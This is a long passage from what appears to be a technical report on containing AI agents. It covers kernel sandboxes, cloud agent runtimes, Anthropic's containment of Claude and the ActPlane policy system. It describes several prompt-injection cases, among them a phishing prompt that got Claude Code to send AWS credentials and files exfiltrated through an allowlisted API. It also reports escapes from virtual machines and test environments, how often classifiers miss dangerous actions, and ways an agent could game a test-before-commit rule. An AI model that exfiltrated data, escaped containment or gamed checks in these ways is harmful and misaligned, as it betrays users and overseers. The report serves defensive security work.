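The list also omits the calls that change resource limits. That half of the claim is closer to the truth, because Linux already prevents an unprivileged process from raising its hard limits, but this protection doesn't come from seccomp.

### Where the project stands

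Red Hat ships OpenShell as a Developer Preview in OpenShift AI 3.5, its platform for running AI software on OpenShift, and plans a Technology Preview, the next stage, for version 3.6. According to Red Hat, the project's backers are NVIDIA, Red Hat, Docker, GitHub, SAP, Google and Dell.

The preview lags behind OpenShell's development. Red Hat's instructions install version 0.0.85, but NVIDIA has since begun a 0.1 series, which it advertises as having a stable release schedule and new isolation methods. Agent Security Index's directory entry *NVIDIA OpenShell* dates version 0.1.7 to 3 November 2026. The current instructions for OpenShift require no privileged setting and no added Linux capability. A customer who follows Red Hat's guide therefore probably gets the older design, with the supervisor inside the sandbox, and should check whether NVIDIA's newer documentation applies to the installed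 version.

On 10 November 2026 NVIDIA gave OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the non-profit that also hosts Kubernetes. Barkley (2026), in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, writes that the organizations building OpenShell into their products will now govern it, and that hundreds of organizations have used it. NVIDIA no longer controls the project alone, which should reassure a customer planning to depend on it. But the new governors are still mostly companies with a product to sell, and the change of governance doesn't test whether OpenShell is secure.

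CNCF (2026) accepted OpenShell at "Sandbox", its lowest maturity level, which is for experimental projects that few organisations have tested in production. The level's name is unrelated to sandboxing agents. In *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026), the French trade publication LeMagIT welcomed the familiar components in NVIDIA's recommended setup, but judged that the cost and the effort of managing it currently look substantial.

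## Agent runtimes on AWS and Google, where the provider runs the kernel

OpenShell needs a kernel built with Landlock, and customers who run their own machines can install one. On many cloud services, Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google chooses the kernel, patches it and limits who can load code into it, though the customer still owns the account and decides which data the agent can reach.

In return, the agent often gets its own kernel, which protects the provider's machines and the other workloads on them. This does much less to protect the data the agent is supposed to use, so the customer mostly has to enforce rules about that data through the cloud's permission system and network instead.

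### Who controls the kernel

On a virtual machine they set up themselves, customers can load eBPF programs, turn on an LSM and read the kernel's events. Which LSM they can use depends on the operating system and its kernel. For example, KubeArmor is an open-source tool that enforces policies on containers through whichever LSM the machine offers. On Amazon Linux 2, it uses BPF-LSM with kernel 5.8 or later and SELinux with 5.4 or earlier, according to AccuKnox's *KubeArmor Support Matrix*.

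Managed Kubernetes gives the customer less control. In Amazon EKS Auto Mode, AWS runs the cluster's machines, called nodes. According to AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane*, the nodes use a version of Bottlerocket, a minimal Linux for containers, with SELinux in enforcing mode. Nobody can log in to a node over SSH. AWS also blocks changes to the virtual machine that could interfere with its management of the node, even if the account's root user attempts them.

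Customers can still add kernel rules by running a security tool on each node. Jadhav's *Enhancing container security in Amazon EKS Auto Mode with KubeArmor* shows how to install KubeArmor this way, since Auto Mode does not accept custom machine images. AWS's own SELinux rules stay in force, and AWS's *Workloads* explains that they apply even to a Pod (Kubernetes' unit of one or more containers) with extra permissions.

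Jadhav's main example, a policy for an unnamed payments company, shows how easily such rules can leave gaps. The policy blocks /bin/bash but allows /bin/sh, which most attackers could use just as well. Jadhav says it contained Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library, by blocking unexpected class loading, but the policy has no rule about class loading, which happens inside the Java process. It also lets Java make TCP connections, which the attack uses to fetch its code. The policy might have stopped a later step, such as running curl.

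AWS replaces every Auto Mode node within 21 days, using its latest image, so a rule that worked in testing may be running on a different kernel three weeks later.

Google's GKE Autopilot, a mode of Google Kubernetes Engine, rejects privileged tools unless they match an allowlist, as Google Cloud's *About privileged workload admission in Autopilot mode* explains. Google has approved allowlists for some partners and open-source projects, and AccuKnox's *CWPP for GKE Autopilot* describes one for KubeArmor. From GKE version 1.35, eligible customers can write allowlists for their own tools once their organisation's administrator enables this.

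With serverless services, the customer has no node. AWS Fargate runs each group of containers in its own isolated environment. It forbids privileged containers and access to the host, according to AWS's *Fargate security considerations for Amazon ECS*. SYS_PTRACE is the only capability customers can add, so they cannot load eBPF programs. SELinux and AppArmor are also unavailable, according to AWS's *Runtime security*. Security tools can instead use ptrace to follow system calls, as Sysdig describes on AWS's partner blog. AWS's own threat-detection service, GuardDuty, has kernel access on Fargate, and AWS lists eBPF among the features its agent supports there.

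| Where the agent runs | Can the customer load eBPF programs? | Can they choose LSM settings? | Can they read kernel events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines the customer manages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EKS Auto Mode | Yes, through a tool on each node | They can add rules but not remove AWS's | Yes, through the same tool |
| GKE Autopilot | Only through an allowlisted tool | Only through an allowlisted tool | Through such a tool, or as Google's findings |
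| Fargate | No | No | System calls through ptrace, or GuardDuty's findings |
| AgentCore, AWS's agent runtime | AWS's security guide offers no way | AWS's security guide offers no way | AWS offers logs of commands, API calls and network traffic |

Landlock and seccomp may still work where the customer cannot load anything into the kernel, because an unprivileged process can apply them to itself. A launcher inside the container could restrict the agent if the provider's kernel includes Landlock and the container's settings allow the necessary system calls. The customer would have to test this, and repeat the test when the provider changes the kernel.

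### Why agents often get a separate kernel

Containers on an ordinary node share its kernel. If code in one container exploits a kernel flaw, it may be able to crash the node or read other containers' data. The workloads that Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* describes as more exposed to this risk include AI agents that write and run code, often without supervision. Landlock and seccomp are part of the same kernel, so a serious enough flaw could defeat them too.

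gVisor, which Google developed and released as open source, puts a substitute kernel in front of the real one. The substitute runs in user space, as a program without special privileges. When Python in a gVisor container calls unlinkat to delete a file, gVisor intercepts the call and handles it with its own code. It reimplements most Linux system calls and makes only limited use of the host's kernel, so many bugs in that kernel are out of the agent's reach. Brewer, in *gVisor*, reports that a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in 2020 did not affect users of the Google products that gVisor protected.

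A microVM is a small virtual machine that boots its own full Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates the microVM from the host. An agent that takes over the guest kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach anything outside the microVM. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* rates microVM isolation as stronger than gVisor's.

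The extra isolation takes more time, processing power and memory. By Google's figures, a gVisor sandbox starts in less than 200 milliseconds and has low base memory use. A microVM takes about one to two seconds to start, and each Pod uses a fixed quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory in addition to what its workload uses. For 100 agents in separate Pods, this overhead totals 25 cores and about 12.7 GiB. Google's microVMs combine two open-source projects, Kata Containers and Cloud Hypervisor, and the figures for AWS's microVMs may be quite different.

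IT Brief New Zealand reports that, in its own test, Google ran 88 agents on one virtual machine with gVisor, 44% more than in the comparison setup. Larger gains came from the way Google scheduled the agents.

gVisor supports only a subset of Linux system calls and cannot run privileged containers. MicroVMs can do both, but Google's do not support GPUs, and they need machines that allow one virtual machine to run inside another. They also suit programs that make huge numbers of small reads and writes, because gVisor adds work to each system call.

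### What a separate kernel does to the customer's rules

A BPF-LSM program on a node attaches to the node's kernel. If the agent runs in gVisor, its call to delete march.db goes to gVisor first, and the node's kernel may never receive a matching request. A rule that worked on an ordinary container could therefore stop working when the customer adds gVisor.

Tenable's *5.10.3 Consider GKE Sandbox for running untrusted workloads* reproduces a security benchmark that lists seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux as incompatible with GKE Sandbox. The benchmark also lists GPUs, which gVisor now supports on GKE, so part of the list is out of date. Customers should test any module they plan to rely on.

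Monitoring tools run into the same problem. Hiroki Suezawa, an engineer at Mercari, said in a Sysdig announcement that gVisor had prevented the company from using Falco, which watches the host's system calls. *Threat Detection in gVisor* (Voznika, 2022) introduced a workaround in which gVisor streams a container's actions to a monitoring process outside the container. The monitor can then raise an alert about a deletion, which is useful but doesn't replace a rule that blocks the deletion.

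To check that an agent is in a sandbox, Google recommends querying Kubernetes for the Pod's runtime. This is more trustworthy than running a command inside the Pod, where compromised code could fake the output. Google's second check compares the kernel version in the Pod ("4.19.0-gvisor" in its example) with the node's ("6.12.94+"). This check runs a command inside the Pod, so it is best done before the agent starts.

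### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore Runtime is AWS's managed service for running agents. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that each user session gets its own microVM with a separate processor allocation, memory and filesystem. AWS patches the kernel. When the session ends, AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory.

This isolates the session strongly but restricts little inside it. Commands have full access to the container's files and to any secrets in the microVM. On AgentCore's persistent filesystems, chmod appears to work, but the permissions have no effect because the agent is the machine's only user. If the agent runs cleanup.py there, it could delete everything in its own workspace, but it could not reach /srv/prod/orders because that directory is on the company's build server.

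The customer's application also has to keep users' sessions separate, because AgentCore does not check which user a session belongs to. If the application attaches Ben's session ID to Ana's request, the request will run in Ben's microVM, which holds Ben's files.

Outside the microVM, the main control is the agent's execution role, which is its identity in IAM, AWS's permission system. Any code in the microVM can fetch the role's credentials from a local metadata address. OpenShell's proxy refuses requests to such addresses, but AgentCore provides one by design, so the role's permissions need to be narrow. AWS warns that the policies its AgentCore command-line tool creates are too broad for production.

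The customer can also connect AgentCore to a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network in their account. Security group rules then limit the agent's outbound connections. An IAM condition can require every runtime to use approved networks, so a developer cannot avoid the restrictions by creating a runtime on another network.

Suppose the company keeps its order records in S3, AWS's storage service, and the execution role allows deletion. A script in the microVM fetches the role's credentials and sends delete requests to S3. Neither the microVM nor a security group that allows connections to S3 blocks these requests.

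A policy on the network's S3 endpoint can block requests that the role allows. AWS's example policy permits only reads from the bucket that holds container images. Under that policy, a request to delete the order records would fail at the endpoint. If the agent needs to read the orders, the customer has to add the bucket that holds them to the policy, preferably with read-only access.

AWS also suggests placing a gateway in front of the runtime to check callers' permissions and screen requests and responses. This guardrail works at the application layer. A caller who can reach the runtime directly bypasses it, so the customer has to configure the runtime to accept requests only from the gateway.

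CloudTrail, AWS's record of API calls, identifies who called AgentCore, and a separate log holds the text of commands sent through AgentCore's command interface. An entry in that log might read "python cleanup.py", but it would not list the files the script deleted.

### Google's Agent Sandbox

Google's Agent Sandbox runs on the customer's GKE cluster, so the customer has more to configure than on AgentCore. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) announced its general release on 20 May 2026. An administrator writes a sandbox template, and an application requests a sandbox based on it. Google Cloud intends the product mainly for use with gVisor, though it supports other runtimes.

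Starting a Pod from scratch can be slow, so Agent Sandbox can keep a "warm pool" of Pods that have already started. Royal and Hockin report that a cluster can allocate 300 sandboxes a second, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds each. To get this speed, the customer pays for some idle capacity.

The network is closed by default, and the template lists any destinations the agent may reach. This is probably the product's most useful setting for a company worried about leaks, because an agent that reads a malicious web page cannot send a file to the attacker's server unless the template allows the connection.

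In GKE Sandbox, the isolation layer underneath, Pods in gVisor cannot reach the node's metadata, but Pods in microVMs can unless a network policy blocks access. A customer who switches from gVisor to microVMs for stronger isolation could therefore expose that metadata to its Pods.

### Google's threat detection

Google offers two services that watch for attacks while agents run. Container Threat Detection covers GKE. On each node, a privileged container works with Google's eBPF programs to collect events. Google Cloud's *Use Container Threat Detection* lists a limit of 0.125 virtual processors and 450 MB of memory for the service, and a detection delay of minutes. Agent Platform Threat Detection, still in preview, covers Agent Runtime, Google's managed service for agents.

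Both services report suspected attacks and leave the response to the customer. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists a detector for bulk deletion, so cleanup.py might trigger a finding, but only after it had deleted the files. The process that collects events can take up to a minute to start, and a short script may finish before then.

Neither service stores events it classifies as harmless. This limits how much customer data Google keeps, but it also means that an absence of findings is poor evidence of what an agent did. For example, a customer who wants to know in March which files an agent opened in January probably can't find out from these services.

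The defaults on GKE also need checking. Google Cloud's *Container Threat Detection overview* lists the detectors that are off by default, including those for compilers and for searches for Google Cloud credentials. Leaving the compiler detector off makes sense because coding agents run compilers all the time, but most customers would want to know about credential searches. Findings also include environment variables by default, so a password stored in one can be copied into the security console.

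Google recommends against running other security detection tools in a cluster that already has Container Threat Detection, because they can make it malfunction. This complicates using KubeArmor to block actions and Google's service to report on the rest. Customers who use gVisor should also trigger a test detector from inside a sandbox to check that detection works there, since Google's service collects events from the node's kernel.

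### Which controls prevent an action

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| gVisor or microVM isolation | Prevents direct access to the host and other sandboxes, unless the isolation has a flaw |
| KubeArmor with a "Block" rule | Prevents the file access, program or connection that the rule covers |
| IAM permissions | Prevent cloud operations that the agent's role does not allow |
| Security groups and Kubernetes network policies | Prevent connections to destinations outside the rules |
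| S3 endpoint policy | Prevents forbidden storage requests that pass through the endpoint |
| KubeArmor with an "Audit" rule | Reports only |
| gVisor's event stream | Reports only |
| CloudTrail, command logs and network flow logs | Report only |
| GuardDuty and Google's two detection services | Report only |

Jadhav suggests using a GuardDuty finding to trigger a new KubeArmor rule automatically. The customer would have to write a small program to do this. The rule could prevent the next attempt, but the action that caused the finding would already have happened.

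### What the isolation leaves open

An agent can do serious damage without leaving its sandbox, because it may have legitimate access to databases, APIs and storage that run outside it. Google Cloud warns that each of these needs its own protection. The drivers that connect storage to a Pod are a particular concern because some have privileged access to the node, and a flaw in one could expose the node's kernel despite the sandbox.

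The agent's cloud identity is the more ordinary problem. *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails* (Bhangale, 2026) describes an attacker who gets an agent to copy data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, directly into a project outside the company. IAM allows the request because the agent has permission to use the data. At the firewall, the request looks like an ordinary encrypted connection to BigQuery.

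Google's VPC Service Controls put a boundary around a group of cloud projects and block attempts to copy data outside it. Since June 2026, customers have been able to write rules for individual agents. They can also specify tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to software. For example, a rule could let an agent read from Google Workspace but not send email.

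A boundary based on destinations doesn't stop harmful actions that stay inside it. If the agent's role can delete the order records, an injected instruction can make it delete them without sending anything out. The agent could also copy customer data to another internal project that half the company can read. Both requests come from a valid identity and go to an approved service, so the customer has to prevent them by removing those permissions from the role.

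## What held and what failed in Anthropic's containment of Claude

An attacker can also use a company's approved services to get data out, as Anthropic learned about one of its own products in January 2026. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering post from May 2026, covers that incident and several others, and explains the compromises behind three designs. Anthropic is describing its own products, and most of the post's figures come from its own data.

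The three products in the post run on Anthropic's servers or on users' machines, so a customer cannot simply copy them into a cloud account. But they use the same Linux mechanisms, and the failures of their users and network rules would be just as likely elsewhere. For cloud deployments, Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a private network with no route to the internet and a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic except to a proxy. The customer runs this proxy outside the agent's environment, and it does much the same job as OpenShell's proxy. The guide also warns that an agent with read-only access to a code directory can still read any passwords stored there.

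### Three designs

| Product | What isolates the code | What the agent can damage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files in the container | It cannot reach the user's own files |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | An operating-system sandbox on the user's machine | The project folder | The user has to judge exceptions |
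| Claude Cowork, an agent for office work | A full virtual machine on the user's desktop | The folders the user connects | Security tools cannot see inside |

The chat service is the easiest to contain because the machine holds nothing of the user's except what they upload. Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another, much as a cloud provider does.

Claude Code needs the developer's files, shell and network to be useful. On Linux its sandbox uses bubblewrap, a tool that isolates programs with namespaces. Commands can write only inside the project folder, and their network traffic must go through a proxy outside the sandbox. These limits also apply to any program a command starts, so cleanup.py could not delete /srv/prod/orders.

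The sandbox does not cover Claude Code's built-in tools, its MCP servers or its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). To cover them too, Anthropic advises running the entire Claude Code process inside a sandbox. A process outside the sandbox also decides whether to apply it to each command, and a tired user or a persuasive injected prompt can get that process to make an exception.

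Cowork's users often can't read shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that never depended on their judgment. At first everything, including the harness, ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could grant exceptions. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved the harness onto the user's computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine.

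Anthropic says this had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still restricts the code that Claude runs. That seems a little generous. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* says that Claude's file tools and web fetches now run directly on the user's computer, where an application-layer permission system limits them. The virtual machine's boundary therefore applies when Claude opens a file with a shell command, but not when it opens the same file with its file tool. Customers who deploy Claude Code themselves can avoid this split, since all the configurations in Anthropic's deployment guide put the harness inside the boundary.

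### How closely people read permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before every file change, shell command and network request. Users approved about 93% of these prompts. Most of the actions were presumably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved them too, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than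 developers at work, who may refuse more often. That difference is less likely to explain the decline over a session, which would be expected from approval fatigue.

By August, users were approving 97% of individual prompts. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, so they evidently do say no when a question seems worth their time. A company that relies on human approval should probably ask for it rarely, and for whole plans or lasting permissions.

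In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A common type of rule covers every command that starts with "python", so it would allow "python cleanup.py".

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic gives no matching figure for harm prevented. But commands that stay within the sandbox's limits no longer need a prompt, so a larger share of the remaining prompts concern something outside those limits, where a person's attention is most useful.

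### A classifier in place of the user

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, decides whether to allow an action. Some actions skip this check, including file reads and edits inside the project. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool output because it might contain injected instructions.

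Anthropic's May post says auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The figure comes from a test on 52 real cases from Anthropic's staff, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

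In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The classifier made these errors even though, unlike the kernel, it has access to the user's messages.

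In the August study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of those it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943. But the testers were clicking through prompts, and someone who reads each command closely should do much better. Auto mode's 11% miss rate is a big improvement on inattentive approval, but it is far too high for the only safeguard on a production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

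### The request that worked 24 times out of 25

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran an internal exercise in which a phishing email persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one of its steps was to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

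Anthropic's model-layer defences compare what the agent does with what the user asked for. Here the user had unknowingly asked for what the agent did, so there was no mismatch to detect. Asking the employee to approve the command would probably not have helped much either, since they already believed the email. According to Anthropic, only the environment could have stopped this, through a network rule that blocked the outside address or a file rule that kept the credentials out of reach. Both rules work regardless of who wrote the request and why.

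The default sandbox would have provided only the network rule. Anthropic says it denies network access but allows file reads, so Claude could have read the credentials but not sent them. Once a developer opens the network for another purpose, a file rule is also needed. In a cloud account, even a file rule may not be enough, because the agent may be able to get credentials from the metadata service without opening a file.

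Anthropic has since added "hard denies" to auto mode, which are actions the classifier is supposed to refuse even when the user asks for them. They include sending secrets to outside services, so the classifier might catch a similar prompt today. This still depends on a model recognising the action, while a firewall only has to match an address.

### Data that left through an approved destination

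Cowork limits network traffic to an allowlist of approved addresses, which must include Anthropic's own API for the product to work. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) credits the security firm PromptArmor with finding a way to abuse this. Instructions hidden in a file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

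The virtual machine held, and the proxy applied its rule as written. The allowlist entry for the API was meant to let Claude reach its model, but it also gave Claude access to the API's file-upload service, which anyone with an account can use. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a grant of capability, because it gives the agent every function available at that address.

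Most of the addresses on a typical company's list have this problem. A code-hosting site accepts pushes to anybody's repository, and a cloud storage service holds buckets for millions of other customers. Before approving an address, a customer should therefore check whether an outsider with an account there could receive files. If so, the rule needs to limit the account or the operation as well as the address.

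Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that intercepts requests to its API and passes only those with the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, but an agent that gained root there might be able to tamper with the proxy.

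A proxy that does not decrypt traffic cannot make this kind of check. Anthropic's open-source sandbox for Claude Code does not decrypt traffic by default and relies on the hostname that the program supplies. The company's deployment guide warns that code inside the sandbox could use this to reach hosts that are not on the allowlist.

### Isolation also shuts out the customer's monitoring

Companies commonly run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to monitor processes, files and connections for signs of an attack. Corporate security teams evaluating Cowork asked why their EDR could not see inside it. From the host, the whole virtual machine looks like a single process. The boundary that isolates Claude from the user's computer also prevents the EDR on that computer from monitoring Claude, just as gVisor hides a container's system calls from tools on the node.

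Anthropic's substitute is to export logs. In May 2026 administrators could only retrieve events after the fact, but Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* now describes a real-time stream in OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. Cowork exports nothing until an administrator sets up a destination. By default, current versions leave out prompt text and tool inputs. A device setting can add them, but not for sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app.

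Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a separate interface that gives compliance teams transcripts of prompts, responses and tool calls. The feature is in beta and excludes sessions run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, which is awkward for customers who chose one of those services to keep their agents within their existing cloud arrangements.

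These records describe the session at the level of the harness. Like AgentCore's command log, they probably don't list each file that a script deletes. They also come from the product being monitored, whereas EDR software collects its own evidence. Anthropic concedes that after a successful prompt injection, the log may contain only an authorised API call that succeeded.

A customer that runs agents in virtual machines in its own cloud can do better, because it controls the image and can install monitoring software in it. An agent with root access could switch that software off, so the customer should send the events to another machine as they happen and treat it as a warning if they suddenly stop.

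### Did the hardened components hold?

Anthropic's main lesson is to be wary of custom components. In its experience, the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held, while the software it had written around them failed. Its main example is the allowlist proxy. Claude Code also had three vulnerabilities that let a project's files trigger code before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

GitLab's security advisory *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the open-source sandbox. If a policy listed no allowed domains, the sandbox did not properly enforce its network limits, so a customer who wanted no network access could end up with an open network. Anthropic has fixed this. NIST's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that several versions of Cowork started their virtual machine without checking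 whether someone had altered its disk image, so even a hypervisor that worked correctly could boot a system that an attacker had modified.

The claim that the standard parts held needs a qualification. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that in July 2026, two months after Anthropic's post, researchers reached data across a Mac by combining a flaw in the Linux kernel inside Cowork's virtual machine with an overly broad connection to the host's files. The guest kernel was part of the failure, though the hypervisor was not the weak point. Anthropic had counted six isolation mechanisms in Cowork, only two of which would still work if an agent gained root in the virtual machine.

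Containment has also failed in AI companies' own test and training systems. OpenAI paused some training after its models broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner left one of Anthropic's evaluation environments connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

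Anthropic's advice to prefer established components is still sound, because far more people have attacked gVisor than any one company's proxy. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the custom code had a harder task. A hypervisor keeps two systems apart in the same way for every customer, whereas the proxy has to determine which uploads are legitimate, which depends on the product and on who owns the receiving account.

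Customers can use standard parts, such as the Envoy proxy, but they still have to write the proxy's rules, choose which folders to connect and decide where the harness runs. Those choices deserve most of the testing, including attempts to do what the policy forbids. A single connection attempt from inside a sandbox with an empty allowlist could have exposed the network bug.

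## ActPlane's rules about the order of an agent's actions

The controls described so far check each action separately. A Landlock rule, for example, allows or forbids writing to a folder regardless of what the agent did earlier. But developers also give agents instructions like "run the tests before you commit" (record changes in the project's history), which allow a command only after the agent has done something else. Zheng and colleagues' research system, ActPlane, uses eBPF to enforce such rules in the kernel. It also gives an agent that breaks a rule an explanation instead of just an error code.

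### Which instructions suit the kernel

Zheng and colleagues studied the instructions that developers wrote for agents in 64 software repositories. They found 2,116 statements and classed 1,361 as policies. About 83% of the policies concern something the operating system can observe, such as a program starting or a file changing, and 16% depend on several events. These shares are approximate because language models cross-checked the classification and people reviewed only 100 randomly chosen policies.

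Only 607 policies, or 45%, suit enforcement in the kernel. About 17% have no effect that the operating system can observe, such as an instruction to keep replies short. The remaining 38% are about what goes into a file. For example, a project may require a comment above every public function. The kernel handles the write that saves the file but receives only a string of bytes, so a linter, a program that checks source code for style and common mistakes, is much better suited to that rule.

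Most of the observable policies (73.6%) also require knowledge of the project or the task. "Run the tests" means "go test" in one repository and "pnpm test" in another, so a security team can't write one set of rules for the whole company. Zheng and colleagues instead had an AI agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, translate the policies into rules. It read each of the 607 policies along with its repository and wrote rules that ActPlane's compiler accepted, at a cost of about 2.8 cents per policy. Only two policies needed a second attempt. However, a rule can compile without matching the policy, and poor translations caused many of the errors in the later tests.

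### Testing before a commit, step by step

A project called cc-connect, written in the Go language, wants agents to test their changes before committing them. In ActPlane, its rule has five parts:

| Part | In this rule |
|---|---|
| Source: what ActPlane tracks | The program "claude", whose processes get the label AGENT |
| Target: the action in question | Running git with the argument "commit" |
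| Gate: the condition that permits it | "go test" has succeeded since the last change to a .go file |
| Effect: what happens otherwise | ActPlane kills the git process |
| Reason: the text for the agent | An instruction to run the tests first |

Suppose the agent is fixing a bug in server.go. ActPlane doesn't search through a log each time the agent tries to commit. It keeps a small record in the kernel of whether the gate is open, and updates it as events happen:

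| Event | Gate afterwards |
|---|---|
| The agent runs "go test" and every test passes | Open |
| It edits server.go | Closed |
| It runs "git commit", and ActPlane kills git | Closed |
| It runs "go test" and one test fails | Closed |
| It edits server.go again | Closed |
| It runs "go test" and every test passes | Open |
| It runs "git commit", which succeeds | Open |

The gate depends on the exit code, the number that a program returns to the kernel when it finishes. A passing test run returns 0. ActPlane reads this code as the process ends, so a test run that fails or crashes does not open the gate.

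The rule also works if the agent puts its commands in a file called release.sh and asks the harness to run "bash release.sh". The new shell inherits the label AGENT from the process that started it, git inherits it from the shell, and starting git with the argument "commit" matches the target as before.

An agent can easily satisfy the rule without doing what the developers wanted. It could test a single package, or delete the failing test and run the rest, and "go test" would still return 0. If the rule's pattern matches any program named "go", a one-line script with that name could also satisfy the rule. These loopholes matter more when an attacker controls the agent than when the agent just forgets to run the tests.

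The rule can also be too strict, because even a harmless edit, such as correcting a comment, closes the gate. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a different team, tested a similar rule for agents that change database records. Its version check refused an action if the record had changed since the agent read it, and this blocked 80% of the actions that followed harmless changes. A check on only the facts that mattered blocked none of these, but it missed all five hazards that its conditions did not cover, while the version check caught three of them. Rerunning tests usually takes little effort, so blocking after any edit seems right for commits. It would be more annoying if each small edit required a new approval from a manager.

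Rules about order can also be enforced outside the kernel. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which applies them while the model is generating a tool call. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues check each call after the model has generated it, using rules that can include "since" conditions. They prove that the checker's decisions match the formal meaning of the policy. In a customer-service benchmark, 411 of the 1,702 calls their system stopped had an ordering problem, such as cancelling a flight before looking up its details.

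That guarantee requires every consequential tool call to pass through the checker. A tool that cancels flights can meet this condition because each cancellation is a separate call. The condition is much harder to meet with a shell, where a single call can start a hundred programs.

### Labels that only accumulate

AGENT is an information-flow label, which marks anything that a source may have influenced. ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network endpoints, and copies them when a process starts another program, reads or writes a file, or makes a connection. Labels for sensitive data are a form of taint.

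Suppose a policy gives the label SECRET to .env, a file that often holds passwords, and forbids processes with that label from connecting to outside addresses. A Python script reads .env, so its process gets the label. The script writes out.txt, which gets the label too. An hour later the agent uses curl to upload out.txt. Curl gets the label when it reads the file, so its connection breaks the rule even though it never opened .env.

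Labels accumulate and do not normally disappear, so the rule still applies however long the agent waits. But ActPlane labels whole files and processes and does not track which bytes came from where. If the script reads one harmless setting from .env and then writes a sales report, the report also becomes SECRET. Zheng and colleagues call this over-tainting, and in a long session it can leave the agent unable to do much.

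The harness is particularly hard to handle because everything the agent reads passes through it. If the harness opens .env with its own file tool, it becomes SECRET, and so does every command it starts afterwards. The network rule would then block the harness from reaching its own model. An exception for the model's address would fix this but would also let the password reach the model's provider.

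Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear inherited labels. This seems to conflict with the rule that new processes inherit labels. A customer should find out exactly which labels a fresh subprocess clears, because the SECRET label would protect very little if an agent could remove it by starting another program.

A label also shows only that information may have arrived by a route ActPlane observes, so information may have arrived even when there is no label.

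### Notify, block and kill

Each rule has one of three effects. "Notify" reports a match and lets the action go ahead. "Block" makes the kernel refuse the operation before it happens, so the agent can try something else. "Kill" ends the process after the operation has started, which suits a compromised agent that should not get another attempt.

ActPlane needs BPF-LSM to block an action, and its documentation lists a function that checks whether BPF is among the kernel's active security modules. If it isn't, rules can only notify or kill, because ActPlane's other hooks, called tracepoints, run after the event, as Galletta (2026) explains in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*.

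Killing git is probably enough to enforce the commit rule, because git has some work to do between starting and recording a commit. Killing a process after it has deleted a file would be too late, so another of the project's examples uses "block" in a rule that protects a data folder.

Of the clauses Codex wrote for the 607 policies, 66% only notify, 29% block and 5% kill. An auditor who finds an ActPlane rule about an action therefore can't assume that ActPlane would have stopped that action.

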